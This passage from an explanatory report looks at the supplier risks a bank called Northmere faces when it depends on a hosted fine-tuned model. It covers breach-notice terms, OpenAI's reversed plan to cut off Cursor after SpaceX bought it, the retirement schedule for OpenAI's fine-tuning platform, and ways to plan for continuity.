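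- *Breach notice.* With attackers as quick as the one who broke into LiteLLM in October, Northmere needs a first warning within hours, even if the provider doesn't yet know the cause. The term should also cover flaws like those in *ModeLeak*, where a customer would want to know if its own data had been within reach and what the logs show, even if there was no confirmed theft.

### When the service ends

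STRIDE treats denial of service as something an attacker does, but a provider can also withdraw a service lawfully. Cursor, a programming tool that offered models from several companies, came close to losing access to OpenAI's models in 2026. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor's parent company on 14 August. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) announced that OpenAI intended to end the contract on 12 November because it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service.

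OpenAI did not mention any rule that Cursor had broken. The contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership, and OpenAI said it was giving the longest notice the contract provided, which came to 76 days. Cursor would receive no new models in the meantime.

The cut-off never took effect. According to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*, OpenAI extended access on 12 November without setting a new end date. On 2 December it announced a new agreement, which includes stronger protections on how the product uses OpenAI's models and their outputs, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). By then SpaceX had renamed the product Grok Build. Cursor's users ended up with more OpenAI models than before, though for three months nobody could have confidently predicted this.

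Cursor would probably have survived the loss. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* quotes the Cursor chief executive as saying that OpenAI's models served only about 5% of Cursor's user traffic, though the company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure". Users could also have reached the models with their own OpenAI accounts or through Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds. Northmere would be much worse off, because all its scores come from one fine-tuned model, which no other company can run if the provider has never handed over the parameters.

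Providers also retire services for ordinary commercial reasons. OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform to new work in stages:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that had never fine-tuned a model could no longer start |
| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days lost the ability to train new ones |
| 6 January 2027 | The remaining customers lose it too |

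Existing fine-tuned models will run until OpenAI retires the base model, which is due on 14 January 2027 for GPT-4.1. A bank that had fine-tuned GPT-4.1 would lose its model eight days after losing the ability to train a successor on the same platform. It would have had eight months' warning that training was ending, but the notice listed for GPT-4.1's retirement is only three months. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, with exceptions for safety and compliance, so Northmere should read such a policy closely before relying on the longer figure. Some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity that keeps a retired model running.

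The same model can remain available longer on one host than on another. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a Microsoft blog post, said that current customers could continue training versions of GPT-4o on Microsoft's platform. It also mentioned an earlier promise to keep running fine-tuned models after their base models retire. Before training a model, a customer should ask its host how long it will support both training and running it.

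If Northmere takes four weeks to fine-tune and test a replacement model, and its risk committee takes another ten weeks to approve it, the bank needs 98 days' notice. With the 76 days that Cursor had, it would be without a model for about three weeks. The bank could negotiate a longer notice period that also applies if the bank changes owner, or get a second model approved in advance. A small classifier trained in-house might be good enough as the second model, even if it scores a little worse.

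The bank should also keep its training data, settings and test applications outside the provider's cloud, and insist on receiving the finished parameters. If the provider refuses, Northmere can instead fine-tune an open-weight model that another company could run. Either way, it should switch the live service off for a day each year to find out whether the loan officers can cope without it.
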